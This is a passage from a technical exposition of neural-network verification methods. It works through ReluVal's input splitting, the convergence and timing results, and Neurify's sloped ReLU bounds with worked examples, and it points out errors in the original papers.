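| x in [4, 6], y in [1, 3] | [11, 21] | [5, 9] | [2, 16] |
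| x in [4, 6], y in [3, 5] | [17, 27] | [7, 11] | [6, 20] |

Together the two halves give [2, 20], compared with a true range of [6, 16]. Wang and colleagues describe the property as an angle below 20, but their formula also allows exactly 20, and the new interval proves only the formula's version. Halving x in the last box gives [7, 18] and [8, 19], which proves both versions. The choice of input to split also matters, because halving x first would have given [1, 20] and [2, 21], which prove neither version.

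Symbolic intervals prove this property without any splitting, so the network for max(x, y) is a better test of the two techniques together. Its inputs lie between 0 and 1, its true output range is [0, 1], and ReluVal's symbolic intervals gave [0, 2]. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2, and ReluVal always halves the longer side of a box, or the x side if the two are equal.

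| Boxes analysed | Highest upper bound | Boxes still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The unit square | 2 | 1 |
| Its 2 halves | 1.5 | 2 |
| Its 4 quarters | 1.5 | 1 |
| The 2 halves of the undecided quarter | 1.25 | 2 |
| The 4 quarters of that quarter | 1.25 | 1 |
| The 2 halves of the last undecided box | 1.125 | 0 |

If y is at least x throughout a box, the neuron that computes max(0, y − x) is always on, x cancels, and the bound is exact. If y is at most x throughout, the neuron is always off and the bound is also exact. Error remains only in boxes that cross the line y = x, and it shrinks as those boxes get smaller. ReluVal needs 15 passes here. A uniform grid of boxes as small as the last two would have 32 cells, most of them where larger boxes suffice. ReluVal can only cut parallel to the axes, so some box always crosses the line. Hjort and Rezine's hyperplane cuts remove this restriction.

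### How fast the error shrinks

Wang and colleagues use a theorem from interval analysis to show that splitting works in general. Let w(X) be the width of the widest input range in a box X. The theorem assumes that there is a number L, a Lipschitz constant, such that for every box Y inside X, the output interval F(Y) from plain propagation has a width of at most L·w(Y). Now cut every input's range into N equal pieces, bound each of the small boxes that result, and take the union of their output intervals. The union is wider than the true output range by at most

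2L·w(X)/N.

Each small box has width w(X)/N, so its output interval is at most L·w(X)/N wide. That interval contains at least one true output, so neither of its ends can lie more than L·w(X)/N beyond the true range. The error can occur at both ends, which gives the factor of 2 in the bound.

In *(Extended) Interval Analysis*, Brucker and Stell (2025) proved this bound for functions of one variable in the proof assistant Isabelle, and named the security analysis of neural networks as an application. Their version assumes that the interval function agrees with f on single points and is inclusion isotonic, and that both it and f are Lipschitz continuous.

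Every finite ReLU network meets these conditions, because a ReLU never widens an interval and an affine step multiplies the largest width by at most the largest row sum of absolute weights. The product of these row sums over all layers can therefore serve as L. For the steering network this product is 5 × 2 = 10, although L = 7 is enough, because plain intervals in effect use coefficients of 3 and 4 for the two inputs. With L = 7 and w(X) = 4, the theorem limits the error to 56/N. The actual error is 12/N, which is 12 for the whole box. When both ranges are halved, the four small boxes together give [3, 19], which is too wide by 6.

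Wang and colleagues expect refinement to converge faster on stable networks, whose outputs change little when their inputs change, because these networks have low Lipschitz constants. But L is the Lipschitz constant of the interval calculation, not of the network's function. In the steering network, the function's constant is 3 and L is 7, because paths of opposite sign cancel in the function but add up in L. A deep network can therefore have a very large L even when its function has a low Lipschitz constant.

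The theorem also covers symbolic intervals, which are never looser than plain ones on the same box. Given exact arithmetic and unlimited time, ReluVal therefore reaches a definite answer in nearly every case. If all true outputs stay at least δ inside the limit, splitting until L·w(X)/N is below δ proves the property. If some input clearly violates the property, so do nearby inputs, and the midpoint of some piece eventually falls among them. But when the worst output lies exactly on the limit, splitting may go on forever. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* classes ReluVal as a complete method, which is correct except in this borderline case.

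Cutting each of d input ranges into N pieces creates Nᵈ boxes, but the ReluVal paper's printed formula takes the union of only N. It combines the first pieces of all the ranges, then the second pieces, and so on, which for two inputs selects only the boxes along one diagonal of the grid. Using only these boxes would be unsound. For x − y on the unit square with N = 2, both diagonal boxes give [−½, ½], but the output at x = 1 and y = 0 is 1. The formula is probably a notation error, since ReluVal's bisections cover the whole input box, but it makes refinement appear to need far less computation than it does.

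An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so halving the guaranteed error requires splitting the input region into 2⁵ = 32 boxes, and reducing it tenfold requires 10⁵ = 100,000. For an image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, halving the error requires 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10²³⁶. The theorem still holds for images, but no computer can process that many boxes.

### Choosing which input to halve

ReluVal tries to halve the input that affects the output most, rather than divide the whole region into a uniform grid. It measures each input's effect with the gradient, the slope of the output with respect to each input. In a box where every neuron is stable, the network is linear and each slope is a fixed number. An unstable ReLU has slope 0 in one part of the box and slope 1 in another, so ReluVal computes an interval for the gradient.

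The calculation, which Wang and colleagues call influence analysis, runs backwards through the network. It starts from the last layer's weights. At each hidden layer it multiplies by the slope intervals that the forward pass recorded, [0, 0], [1, 1] or [0, 1], and then by that layer's weights. In the network for max(x, y), the two hidden neurons have slopes [1, 1] and [0, 1] on the unit square. The input x reaches the first with weight 1 and the second with weight −1, so its gradient interval is

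[1, 1] − [0, 1] = [0, 1].

For y it is also [0, 1], and both intervals are exact here. In larger networks they are usually too wide, because this backward pass uses plain interval arithmetic, which treats the slope of each unstable ReLU as independent of the others.

ReluVal then gives each input a smear score, a measure from earlier work on interval methods. The score is the largest absolute value in the input's gradient interval multiplied by the width of the input's range. It is an upper bound on how much the output can change as that input crosses its range. In the steering network, the gradients are exactly 1 for x and 2 for y, and the ranges have widths of 2 and 4. The scores are 2 for x and 8 for y, so ReluVal would halve y's range, which was also the better choice above.

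The paper's pseudocode leaves out the absolute value and multiplies the width by only the upper bound of the gradient interval. An input with a gradient in [−5, −1] would then get a negative score, even if it had more influence than any other. The formula in the paper's text is the one to follow.

### Inputs that need no splitting

Sometimes the gradient interval shows that the output only ever rises, or only ever falls, as one input increases. The extreme outputs then occur at the ends of that input's range, and ReluVal replaces the range with its two end values. Nothing between them needs checking. For the max(x, y) network, neither gradient interval contains a negative number, so the highest output is at x = y = 1 and the lowest at x = y = 0. That gives the exact range, [0, 1], after only the first of the 15 passes, which records the slopes. (Wang and colleagues require a gradient that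 is always positive or always negative, but a slope of 0 does no harm.)

Their argument is sound for a property that limits a single output. Most ACAS Xu properties instead compare the scores of different advisories, and checking only the endpoints can miss a violation of these even when every score is monotonic. Suppose a network with one input x in [0, 1] has the outputs x and max(0, 2x − 1) + ¼, and the first must never exceed the second. Neither output decreases as x increases. The outputs are 0 and ¼ at x = 0, and 1 and 1¼ at x = 1, so the property holds at both ends. But at x = ½ they are ½ and ¼, which violates it. A safe version of the shortcut would bound the gradient of the difference between the two outputs.

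### Times on the ACAS Xu networks

Wang and colleagues wrote ReluVal in about 3,000 lines of C and compared its running times with those of Reluplex on ten properties from the Reluplex paper and five of their own. The times below are totals over all the networks tested, and ">" marks properties on which Reluplex ran out of time.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex, seconds | ReluVal, seconds | Speedup |
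|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: distant, slow intruder; "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | >443,560.73 | 14,603.27 | >30 |
| φ2: same inputs; "clear of conflict" never scores highest | 34 | 123,420.40 | 117,243.26 | 1 |
| φ3: intruder ahead and approaching; not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 35,040.28 | 19,018.90 | 2 |
| φ4: slower intruder ahead, moving away; not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 13,919.51 | 441.97 | 32 |
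| φ5: near intruder from the left; strong right | 1 | 23,212.52 | 216.88 | 107 |
| φ6: intruder far away; "clear of conflict" | 1 | 220,330.82 | 46.59 | 4,729 |
| φ7: large vertical separation; no strong turn | 1 | >86,400 | 9,240.29 | >9 |
| φ8: large vertical separation after weak left; weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 43,200.01 | 40.41 | 1,069 |
| φ9: near intruder after weak right; strong left | 1 | 116,441.97 | 15,639.52 | 7 |
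| φ10: intruder far away; "clear of conflict" | 1 | 23,683.07 | 10.94 | 2,165 |
| φ11: inputs of φ5; strong right scores below "clear of conflict" | 1 | 4,394.91 | 27.89 | 158 |
| φ12: inputs of φ1; "clear of conflict" scores lowest | 1 | 2,556.28 | 0.104 | 24,580 |
| φ13: intruder far away, any direction; "clear of conflict" | 1 | >172,800 | 148.21 | >1,166 |
| φ14: near intruder from the left after a strong turn; strong right | 2 | >172,810.86 | 288.98 | >598 |
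| φ15: near intruder from the right after a strong turn; strong left | 2 | 31,328.26 | 876.80 | 36 |

ReluVal settled all 15 properties. It needed about four hours for φ1, on which Reluplex had spent more than five days without finishing. It also settled φ7, the property about large vertical separation that had defeated Reluplex, in just over two and a half hours. On φ2 the two tools were almost equal, and that property alone accounts for about two thirds of ReluVal's total time. (Wang and colleagues left two networks out of φ2 because rounding errors had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples on them.)

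The paper's headline figure is an average speedup of 200 times, but how it was calculated is unclear. The speedups in the table have an arithmetic mean of about 2,300, mostly because of φ12, a geometric mean of about 120, and a median of 107. Dividing Reluplex's total time by ReluVal's gives a speedup of 8.5. All of these figures would be somewhat higher if Reluplex had finished every property.

Hardware explains part of the difference. The small boxes are independent, so ReluVal can analyse them on many processor cores at once, which is much harder for a solver like Reluplex. Some branches of the tree grow far deeper than others, and at first a few threads worked on these while the rest sat idle. Wang and colleagues therefore moved parts of the deep branches to idle threads. They list 16 cores in their description of the test machine but 8 in the abstract. If Reluplex ran on a single core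 and ReluVal kept 16 busy, ReluVal used more processor time than Reluplex on φ2, φ3 and φ9. The speedups in the hundreds and thousands are too large to be explained by parallelism.

ReluVal's times also vary widely, even between properties with the same network and input box, such as φ5 and φ11. φ5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest of all five scores, while φ11 only requires it to score below "clear of conflict", so φ11 follows from φ5. ReluVal took 217 seconds on φ5 and 28 on φ11. A difference in this direction is expected, because ReluVal splits until its error is smaller than the margin by which the property holds, and φ11's margin is at least as large as φ5's.

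### What each part contributed

Symbolic intervals reduced the error of the output bounds by 85.67 percent compared with plain intervals. Wang and colleagues give this figure only in their introduction and do not explain which boxes it covers. They also measured how much each technique reduced the depth of the bisection tree and the running time.

| Technique | Reduction in greatest depth | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in running time |
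|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Influence analysis | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
| Monotonicity | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

Some of these figures are best cases, since several appear in the text after "up to". The baseline is also not entirely clear. In the table's caption, it is plain intervals for everything, but in the text, influence analysis is compared with halving the inputs in a fixed order.

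The three techniques made ReluVal about 10,000, 25 and 1.2 times faster, respectively. A modest change in depth has such a large effect because each extra level can double the number of boxes. A full tree 28 levels deep ends in about 268 million boxes, while one 14 levels deep ends in 16,384. The speedup from symbolic intervals already accounts for their extra computation, as a symbolic pass over an ACAS Xu network takes about six times as many multiplications as a plain one.

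### Counterexamples and unsafe ranges

Wang and colleagues also compared ReluVal with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which follows gradients from a seed input towards a counterexample. They tested both on 40 ACAS Xu cases in which a counterexample exists. ReluVal found one in every case, while the attack found one in 6 cases with 10 random seeds and in 24 with 50.

Wang and colleagues report that the attack missed 61.2 percent of the cases on average over five seed counts. One of the five entries contains an arithmetic slip (17 successes out of 40 is a miss rate of 57.5 percent, not 58.5), and correcting it lowers the average to 61.0 percent. The attack was still improving at 50 seeds, so these rates partly reflect how long it ran. And if the 40 cases were picked from ReluVal's own results, ReluVal was certain to get a perfect score. The comparison does show that a failed attack is weak evidence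 of safety, because even with 50 seeds the attack found nothing in 16 cases where a violation existed.

In another test, ReluVal mapped where a property fails. One network should advise "strong right" for an intruder at any distance from 400 to 10,000, with the other four inputs fixed. ReluVal split this range into 262,144 pieces, each about 0.04 wide. It proved the property for distances up to 6,402.36 and found counterexamples throughout the rest, though one piece timed out.

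Two similar tests varied only an angle. One found two unsafe ranges, with two points where safe and unsafe inputs meet, and had two timeouts. The other had one such point and one timeout. The timeouts match the borderline case in the convergence argument. However finely ReluVal splits the inputs around a point where the output crosses the limit, there is at least one piece it can't prove safe, and that piece's midpoint may not violate the property. All three tests varied a single input. Covering all five inputs at the same resolution would take 2⁹⁰ boxes.

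### Handwritten digits

The last test used the MNIST digit classifier, which classifies 98.28 percent of test images correctly. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 test images at random and allowed every pixel to change by up to 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. These amounts must refer to the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, because on a scale of 0 to 1 a change of 1 could turn any image into any other. ReluVal proved that changes of up to 1 could not alter the classification of 956 images, and that changes of up to 2 could not alter the classification of 721. For larger changes, the share of images with such a proof fell quickly towards 0 and timeouts became more common.

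The paper's introduction instead reports that 39.4 percent of 5,000 images were proved robust to changes of up to 5. That does not fit a share that falls towards 0 as the changes get larger. It would fit if the 5,000 were the same 1,000 images counted once for each of the five sizes of change.

Wang and colleagues hoped to reduce the timeouts by running ReluVal on graphics processors, but more speed helps little when splitting is so ineffective. If all 784 pixels have the same influence, halving one pixel's range reduces the sum of their smear scores by 1 part in 1,568. A machine a thousand times faster could explore about ten more levels of the tree, but halving every pixel's range once takes 784 levels.

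## Neurify's sloped bounds for unstable neurons

Shrinking the input box helps little when the input is an image with 784 pixels, so a verifier of image classifiers needs good bounds on the large box. ReluVal loses most of its precision at unstable neurons, where it always replaces the lower function with 0 and usually replaces the upper function with a constant. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) changed this rule in a second paper, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*. Their tool, Neurify, encloses an unstable ReLU between two sloped lines, so the bounds keep part of the output's dependence on the inputs. They call this rule symbolic linear relaxation and combine it with a refinement method that uses a linear-programming solver. The affine step and concretization are the same as in ReluVal.

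### From a triangle to two parallel lines

Suppose an unstable neuron's pre-activation z ranges over [l, u], with l negative and u positive. The upper edge of Ehlers' triangle around the ReLU runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). It rises by u over a distance of u − l, so its slope is

λ = u/(u − l),

which lies between 0 and 1, and its height at z is λ(z − l). Neurify uses this edge as its upper line.

The triangle has two lower edges, 0 and z, which meet at the origin. A linear-programming solver can use both, but a symbolic interval stores only one lower function. ReluVal uses 0, while Neurify uses λz, the line through the origin parallel to the upper edge. This is a valid lower bound because λz is at most z when z is positive and is negative when z is negative.

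In the first hidden layer, a neuron's lower and upper functions are the same function, Eq. Putting Eq in place of z gives the functions after the ReLU:

new Eq_low = λ·Eq, and new Eq_up = λ(Eq − l) = λ·Eq − λl.

The lines are parallel because both slopes are computed from the same l and u. They differ only by the constant −λl, which is positive because l is negative.

For example, let Eq be x − 2y + 1, with x and y between 0 and 1. Its range is [−1, 2], so λ is 2/3. Neurify's lower function is (2x − 4y + 2)/3, and its upper function is the lower function plus 2/3. ReluVal would store the constants 0 and 2.

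On a conference poster, Wang and colleagues labelled ReluVal's treatment "dependencies ignored" and Neurify's "partial dependencies". Neurify multiplies every coefficient in Eq by the slope λ, so λ measures how much of the dependencies it keeps. If the neuron is positive on most of its range, λ is close to 1 and the coefficients barely change. As l rises to 0, both of Neurify's functions approach Eq, which is also what a stably active neuron passes on. ReluVal's rule is discontinuous at l = 0. It replaces a first-layer neuron's function with [0, u] when l = −0.001 but keeps the whole function when l = 0.

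The lower line touches the triangle only at the origin and otherwise runs below it, so the two lines enclose a parallelogram with area u·|l|, twice that of the triangle. The extra area comes from using a single lower function with this slope.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, used the same two lines in a method called Fast-Lin, which the Neurify paper cites as concurrent work. Even with the same lines at each neuron, Neurify and Fast-Lin may get different output bounds. Weng, Zhang and colleagues chose parallel lines for computational efficiency, since the lower and upper bounds can then share the same matrix products and differ only in their constant terms. They also found that a method by Wong and Kolter, which starts from the dual of a linear program, leads to the same layer-by-layer procedure for one choice of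 dual variables. Henriksen and Lomuscio (2020), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search*, later adopted the lines too. They report that Neurify's latest code stores one function per neuron and a list of errors, whereas the published method has two functions.

### The largest error at one neuron

The upper line's error is its height above the ReLU. For negative z this is λ(z − l), which grows as z rises towards 0. For positive z it is λ(z − l) − z, which shrinks because λ is less than 1 and reaches 0 at z = u. The error is therefore largest at the ReLU's corner, z = 0, where it equals

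−λl = −ul/(u − l).

The lower line's error is −λl at z = l, falls to 0 at the origin and rises to (1 − λ)u at z = u. Since 1 − λ = −l/(u − l), the error at u is −ul/(u − l), which equals −λl. The upper line has the same maximum error, but only at z = 0.

In the first hidden layer, the largest error of each ReluVal bound is u. The upper bound, the constant u, is too high by u whenever the ReLU returns 0, and the lower bound, 0, is too low by u at z = u. Neurify reduces the largest error of each bound to (1 − λ)u. The size of this reduction depends on where 0 lies in the neuron's range, as three ranges of equal width show.

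| l | u | λ | Neurify's largest error | ReluVal's largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| −5 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| −1 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 |

Neurify's sloped bounds help most for neurons that are nearly always on and little for those that are nearly always off, where ReluVal's error was already small relative to the neuron's range.

Wang and colleagues add that the output error is exponential in the error at each neuron, but the part of their appendix they cite for this only analyses single neurons. They probably mean that the effect of an early error can grow exponentially with the number of layers that follow, because each of those layers multiplies the error by its weights.

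### Why no other line has a smaller maximum error

The appendix proves that Neurify's lines are the best possible by this measure. Write m for the error −ul/(u − l), and suppose that some other upper line, kz + t, has a largest error below m. At z = 0 the ReLU returns 0, so the line's error there is t, and t must be less than m. The line must also stay on or above the ReLU at both ends of the range:

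- at z = u, ku + t ≥ u, so k ≥ 1 − t/u;
- at z = l, kl + t ≥ 0, so k ≤ t/|l|.

A slope k can satisfy both conditions only if 1 − t/u ≤ t/|l|. Solving for t gives t ≥ u|l|/(u + |l|), which is m, and this contradicts t < m. (The printed proof leaves t out of the condition at z = l, but the inequality it derives from that condition is correct.)

Neurify's lower line is exactly m below the ReLU at both ends of the interval. A lower line whose largest error is less than m must therefore be above Neurify's at both ends, and since both lines are straight, it is above Neurify's everywhere in between. At z = 0, Neurify's line and the ReLU are both 0, so the other line is above the ReLU there and is not a valid lower bound.

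The proof covers only multiples of Eq plus a constant. A symbolic interval could hold any linear function of the inputs, but none has a maximum error below m. On the straight line from a corner of the box where Eq = l to a corner where Eq = u, every linear function of the inputs is also a linear function of Eq, so the same argument applies and the error reaches at least m somewhere on the line.

A NeurIPS reviewer of *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) gave a shorter proof. The ReLU is convex (it never bends downwards), so the best upper line touches the function at both ends of the range. Moving an upper line down by its largest error gives a valid lower line with at most the same error, and moving a lower line up does the reverse. The best upper and lower lines must therefore have the same slope.

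The reviewer also pointed out that the upper line is optimal in a stronger sense than the lower one. Every valid upper line must be at least as high as Neurify's at l and u, and therefore at every point between them, so Neurify's is the best choice whatever happens in the rest of the network. The lower line is optimal only in that it minimizes the largest error. A steeper line through the origin is closer to the ReLU for positive z and further away for negative z, so the reviewer suggested that it might be better for a neuron that turns out to be positive in most of the smaller problems a verifier goes on to examine. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower line through the origin, and *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) describes a tool that adjusts the slope at each unstable neuron to tighten the output bounds.

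Neurify's relaxation has the smallest maximum error for a single ReLU, which is why Wang and colleagues call it "the tightest achievable." Small examples show that it does not always give the tightest bounds on the network's output.

### When the two functions differ

Once one layer contains an unstable neuron, the neurons it feeds in the next layer have different lower and upper functions. For such a neuron we know only that Eq_low ≤ z ≤ Eq_up. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to all three keeps them in order:

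max(0, Eq_low) ≤ max(0, z) ≤ max(0, Eq_up).

A linear function below the left-hand side is therefore a sound lower bound for the neuron's output, and one above the right-hand side is a sound upper bound. Each side is a ReLU applied to a single linear function, which is the problem that the two lines already solve. Let Eq_low range over [l_low, u_low] and Eq_up over [l_up, u_up]. If both functions take both signs, Neurify uses the lower line for the first and the upper line for the second:

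new Eq_low = λ_low·Eq_low, with λ_low = u_low/(u_low − l_low),

new Eq_up = λ_up(Eq_up − l_up), with λ_up = u_up/(u_up − l_up).

The slopes now come from different ranges, so they usually differ. Since Eq_low never exceeds Eq_up, l_low ≤ l_up and u_low ≤ u_up. Raising either end of a range raises the slope, so λ_low ≤ λ_up.

In their appendix, Wang and colleagues consider a simpler rule that treats the neuron as having the single range [l_low, u_up] and uses one slope for both functions. They reject it because its largest error is greater. For example, suppose Eq_low ranges over [−2, 1] and Eq_up over [−1, 2]. The separate slopes are 1/3 and 2/3, and the largest error of each relaxation is 2/3. The single range [−2, 2] gives a slope of 1/2 and a largest error of 1.

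Separate ranges make the upper function at least as tight everywhere, but they make the lower function tighter only where Eq_low is negative. Where Eq_low equals 1, for example, the separate slope gives a lower bound of 1/3, which is looser than the 1/2 given by the common slope.

These errors also include only what the new relaxation adds. If Eq_up was already well above z before the ReLU, the new upper function retains λ_up times that gap.

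### Four cases, and a misprint

The two formulas above assume that Eq_low and Eq_up each take both positive and negative values, but a neuron only needs a negative l_low and a positive u_up to be unstable. The signs of u_low and l_up then determine what happens to each function.

If u_low is at most 0, Eq_low is never positive, so max(0, Eq_low) is 0 throughout the box and Neurify sets the new lower function to 0. If l_up is at least 0, Eq_up is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged and Neurify keeps it, much as ReluVal does. The two tests are independent, so there are four cases.

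| u_low | l_up | New Eq_low | New Eq_up |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 0 | negative | 0 | λ_up(Eq_up − l_up) |
| at most 0 | at least 0 | 0 | Eq_up |
| positive | negative | λ_low·Eq_low | λ_up(Eq_up − l_up) |
| positive | at least 0 | λ_low·Eq_low | Eq_up |

Either case can cover a bound of exactly 0, because both give the same result. If l_up is 0, λ_up is 1 and the sloped formula returns Eq_up. If u_low is 0, λ_low is 0 and the lower function is 0 under either rule.

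Equation 8 in the Neurify paper's appendix has the same four results in the same order, but three of the four printed conditions are wrong, almost certainly because of a misprint. The second and fourth rows have identical conditions, u_low > 0 and l_up ≤ 0, even though their results differ. The third row requires u_low ≤ 0 and l_up > 0, but the text below describes it as the case in which both functions span 0. Swapping the conditions of the second and third rows corrects both, and the fourth row needs l_up > 0 instead of l_up ≤ 0.

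A programmer who followed the printed conditions could still write an unsound verifier. The second row would keep an Eq_up that can be negative, which is the mistake that caused the false proof in the earlier example of max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1). The third row can also give an invalid lower bound. If Eq_low ranges over [−2, −1], then λ_low is −1 and the new lower function is −Eq_low, which is at least 1 everywhere, even though the neuron may well output 0.

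The main text does not clarify this, because it gives only the two sloped formulas and drops the subscripts for simplicity. Hjort and Rezine use Neurify's relaxation in their own tool. Their pseudocode tests the two functions separately, and the tests agree with the table above.

Neurify needs both ends of both ranges, so it may evaluate four extreme values per neuron where ReluVal evaluates three. It must also multiply the functions of unstable neurons by their slopes. This extra computation is small compared with the affine steps, so a pass takes about as long as one in ReluVal.

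### The maximum network again

On the network that computes max(x, y) as x + max(0, y − x), with both inputs between 0 and 1, ReluVal's symbolic interval for the output was [x, x + 1], which concretized to [0, 2].

In Neurify, the pre-activation y − x has the range [−1, 1], so λ is ½. The second neuron's functions after the ReLU are ½(y − x) and ½(y − x + 1). Adding x gives the output the symbolic interval

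[½(x + y), ½(x + y + 1)],

which concretizes to [0, 3/2]. The true range is [0, 1], so Neurify has removed half of ReluVal's error. Half of the x in the first term has cancelled against the second, and the two output functions are now ½ apart, where ReluVal's were 1 apart.

The upper function exceeds max(x, y) by ½(1 − |x − y|), which is largest along the line x = y, where the ReLU changes slope. The lower function is below max(x, y) by ½|x − y|, which is largest at the two corners of the box where one input is 0 and the other is 1.

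Better bounds also reduce the need for splitting. Proving that the output never exceeds 1.2 took 15 passes with ReluVal's bounds, but takes 7 with Neurify's lines and the same splitting rule. The first pass, over the unit square, gives an upper bound of 3/2. Halving the range of x gives 7/6 for the left half, which is low enough, and 4/3 for the right half. Halving the right half's range of y proves the limit for the lower quarter but gives 5/4 for the upper one. Splitting that upper quarter in half gives 13/12 and 7/6, both below 1.2, which completes the proof.

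Hjort and Rezine observe that splitting never establishes the exact limit of 1, because after any number of splits, the box containing the corner x = y = 1 still has an unstable neuron and an upper bound above 1.

### A network where each method wins at one end

Neurify's bounds are not always tighter than ReluVal's. The deeper network from the section on ReluVal is an example, and it also has a neuron whose two functions differ. This network takes p = x and q = max(0, y − x) from the network above, computes r = max(0, p − q + ½), and outputs r − p.

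Neurify bounds q between ½(y − x) and ½(y − x + 1). Since q enters r with a negative weight, r's lower function uses q's upper function, and r's upper function uses q's lower one. Before the ReLU, this gives

Eq_low = (3x − y)/2, with range [−½, 3/2],

Eq_up = (3x − y + 1)/2, with range [0, 2].

Here u_low is positive and l_up is 0, so r falls under the last case in the table. Neurify keeps Eq_up and multiplies Eq_low by λ_low, which is (3/2)/(3/2 + 1/2) = 3/4. Subtracting p, which equals x, gives an output between (x − 3y)/8 and (x − y + 1)/2.

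| Method | Output interval |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−1, 3/2] |
| ReluVal | [−1, ½] |
| Neurify | [−3/8, 1] |
| True range | [−¼, ½] |

Neurify's lower end is much better than ReluVal's, because r's lower function still contains an x that offsets the −x. Neurify's upper end is worse because its lower bound for q is ½(y − x), which falls to −½ when x = 1 and y = 0, while ReluVal's was 0. Subtracting a q of −½ overestimates r. Both intervals are sound, so running both methods would prove that the output lies in [−3/8, ½].

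### Where plain intervals are tighter

The same weakness appears with a single ReLU, max(0, x), where x is between −1 and 1. Neurify bounds the output below by ½x and above by ½(x + 1), which gives the interval [−½, 1]. Plain intervals give [0, 1], which is exact. Neurify therefore lacks ReluVal's guarantee that the bounds are never looser than those from plain intervals.

This happens at every unstable neuron in the first hidden layer. If we concretize the neuron's output immediately, plain intervals give [0, u] and Neurify gives [λl, u], whose lower bound is too low by the maximum error. Neurify can recover this loss only when a later neuron combines several functions and their terms cancel. Two unstable neurons are enough to show both outcomes, again with x between −1 and 1.

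| Output | True range | Plain intervals and ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−0.5, 1] |
| max(0, x + 0.6) + max(0, x) | [0, 2.6] | [0, 2.6] | [−0.82, 2.6] |
| max(0, x + 0.6) − max(0, x) | [0, 0.6] | [−1, 1.6] | [−0.32, 1.1] |

ReluVal matches plain intervals in every row because all the neurons are unstable and in the first hidden layer. When the network adds the two neurons, nothing cancels, and Neurify's interval is wider than the other two methods' by 0.82, the sum of the neurons' maximum errors (0.32 and 0.5). When the network subtracts one neuron from the other, most of the dependence on x cancels, and Neurify's interval is 1.42 wide, compared with 2.6 for the other two methods.

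For a network with one hidden layer, we can bound the possible loss. Suppose all the hidden neurons are unstable, with upper bounds uᵢ, maximum errors mᵢ and output weights wᵢ. The plain output interval has width Σ|wᵢ|uᵢ. Neurify's width is the range of the combined linear function plus the sum of the errors, Σ|wᵢ|mᵢ. The range is at most Σ|wᵢ|uᵢ, and is smaller if terms cancel. Since mᵢ is always less than uᵢ, Neurify's interval is less than twice as wide as the plain one even when nothing cancels.

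In a deeper network, a loose lower bound can also make a stable neuron look unstable. Consider max(0, max(0, x) + ¼), with x between −1 and 1. Plain intervals put the second pre-activation in [¼, 5/4], so the outer ReLU is always active. Neurify's lower function for this pre-activation is ½x + ¼, which can be as low as −¼, so Neurify treats the outer neuron as unstable and relaxes it as well. The output interval is then [−3/16, 5/4], while plain intervals give the exact range, [¼, 5/4].

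A verifier can avoid the problem by also computing plain intervals and keeping the tighter lower and upper bounds, which adds little computation. LeCates and Wu's tool, Luna, first computes plain intervals to identify stable neurons.

### Measured widths on digit classifiers

Experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger in a trained network. Wang and colleagues measured the widths of output intervals on three MNIST classifiers, each with two hidden layers of equal size. They let every pixel in 100 random images change by up to 1, 5, 10, 15 or 25, then averaged the widths.

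| Neurons per hidden layer | Plain intervals | Neurify's relaxation | Printed "improvement" | Reduction in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 111.87 | 52.22 | 114.23% | 53.3% |
| 50 | 230.27 | 101.72 | 126.38% | 55.8% |
| 512 | 1,271.19 | 624.27 | 103.63% | 50.9% |

Wang and colleagues calculated the printed percentages by dividing the difference between the two widths by the smaller one, so the percentages can exceed 100 and are easy to misread as reductions in width. For the first network, plain intervals are 114 percent wider than Neurify's, which means Neurify's are about 53 percent narrower. The relaxation roughly halves the width on all three networks, so cancellation outweighs the extra error at individual neurons.

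An average over such different pixel changes mostly reflects the largest ones, because they produce by far the widest intervals. Most neurons are also likely to be unstable under these large changes, so the averages are a poor guide to the small changes for which a proof is most likely to succeed. Measuring the width of each output separately may also understate the benefit. To prove a classification, Neurify subtracts the upper function of another label's score from the lower function of the correct label's score, and shared inputs can cancel again in the difference, which cannot happen with plain intervals.

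These measurements use plain intervals as the baseline, so they don't show how much Neurify improves on ReluVal. For that comparison, Wang and colleagues state only that symbolic linear relaxation cuts on average 59.64 percent more overestimation error than ReluVal's symbolic analysis. This probably means that about 40 percent of ReluVal's error remains, but they don't name the networks or boxes behind the figure. It can't safely be combined with the 85.67 percent reduction that ReluVal achieved over plain intervals, because nothing indicates that the two averages cover the same cases.

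For a more direct comparison, Wang and colleagues replaced only ReluVal's bounds with the sloped bounds and kept input bisection. They ran this version on 100 random images for each of the three classifiers, with pixel changes of up to 10 and a limit of 600 seconds. It settled 15 percent more cases on average than the original ReluVal. For larger changes, it still usually ran out of time because of bisection.

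## Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

Halving one pixel's range may leave every unstable neuron unstable, even though these neurons cause all the error in the bounds. Neurify therefore splits on a neuron, considering the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off. In each case, the neuron's ReLU is linear. Wang and colleagues call this directed constraint refinement.

### A split by hand

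The Neurify poster by Wang and colleagues has a small example with inputs x and y between 0 and 1. The network outputs

max(0, 2x − 3y) + max(0, x + 4y),

and the property to prove is that this never exceeds 5.5. The pre-activation x + 4y ranges over [0, 5], so its neuron is stable. The other pre-activation, 2x − 3y, ranges over [−3, 2]. Neurify's upper line for that neuron is (2/5)(2x − 3y + 3), which makes the output's upper function 1.8x + 2.8y + 1.2. Its maximum is 5.8, at x = y = 1, so the bound is too loose for a proof. The network's actual output at that point is 5, so the point is not a counterexample either.

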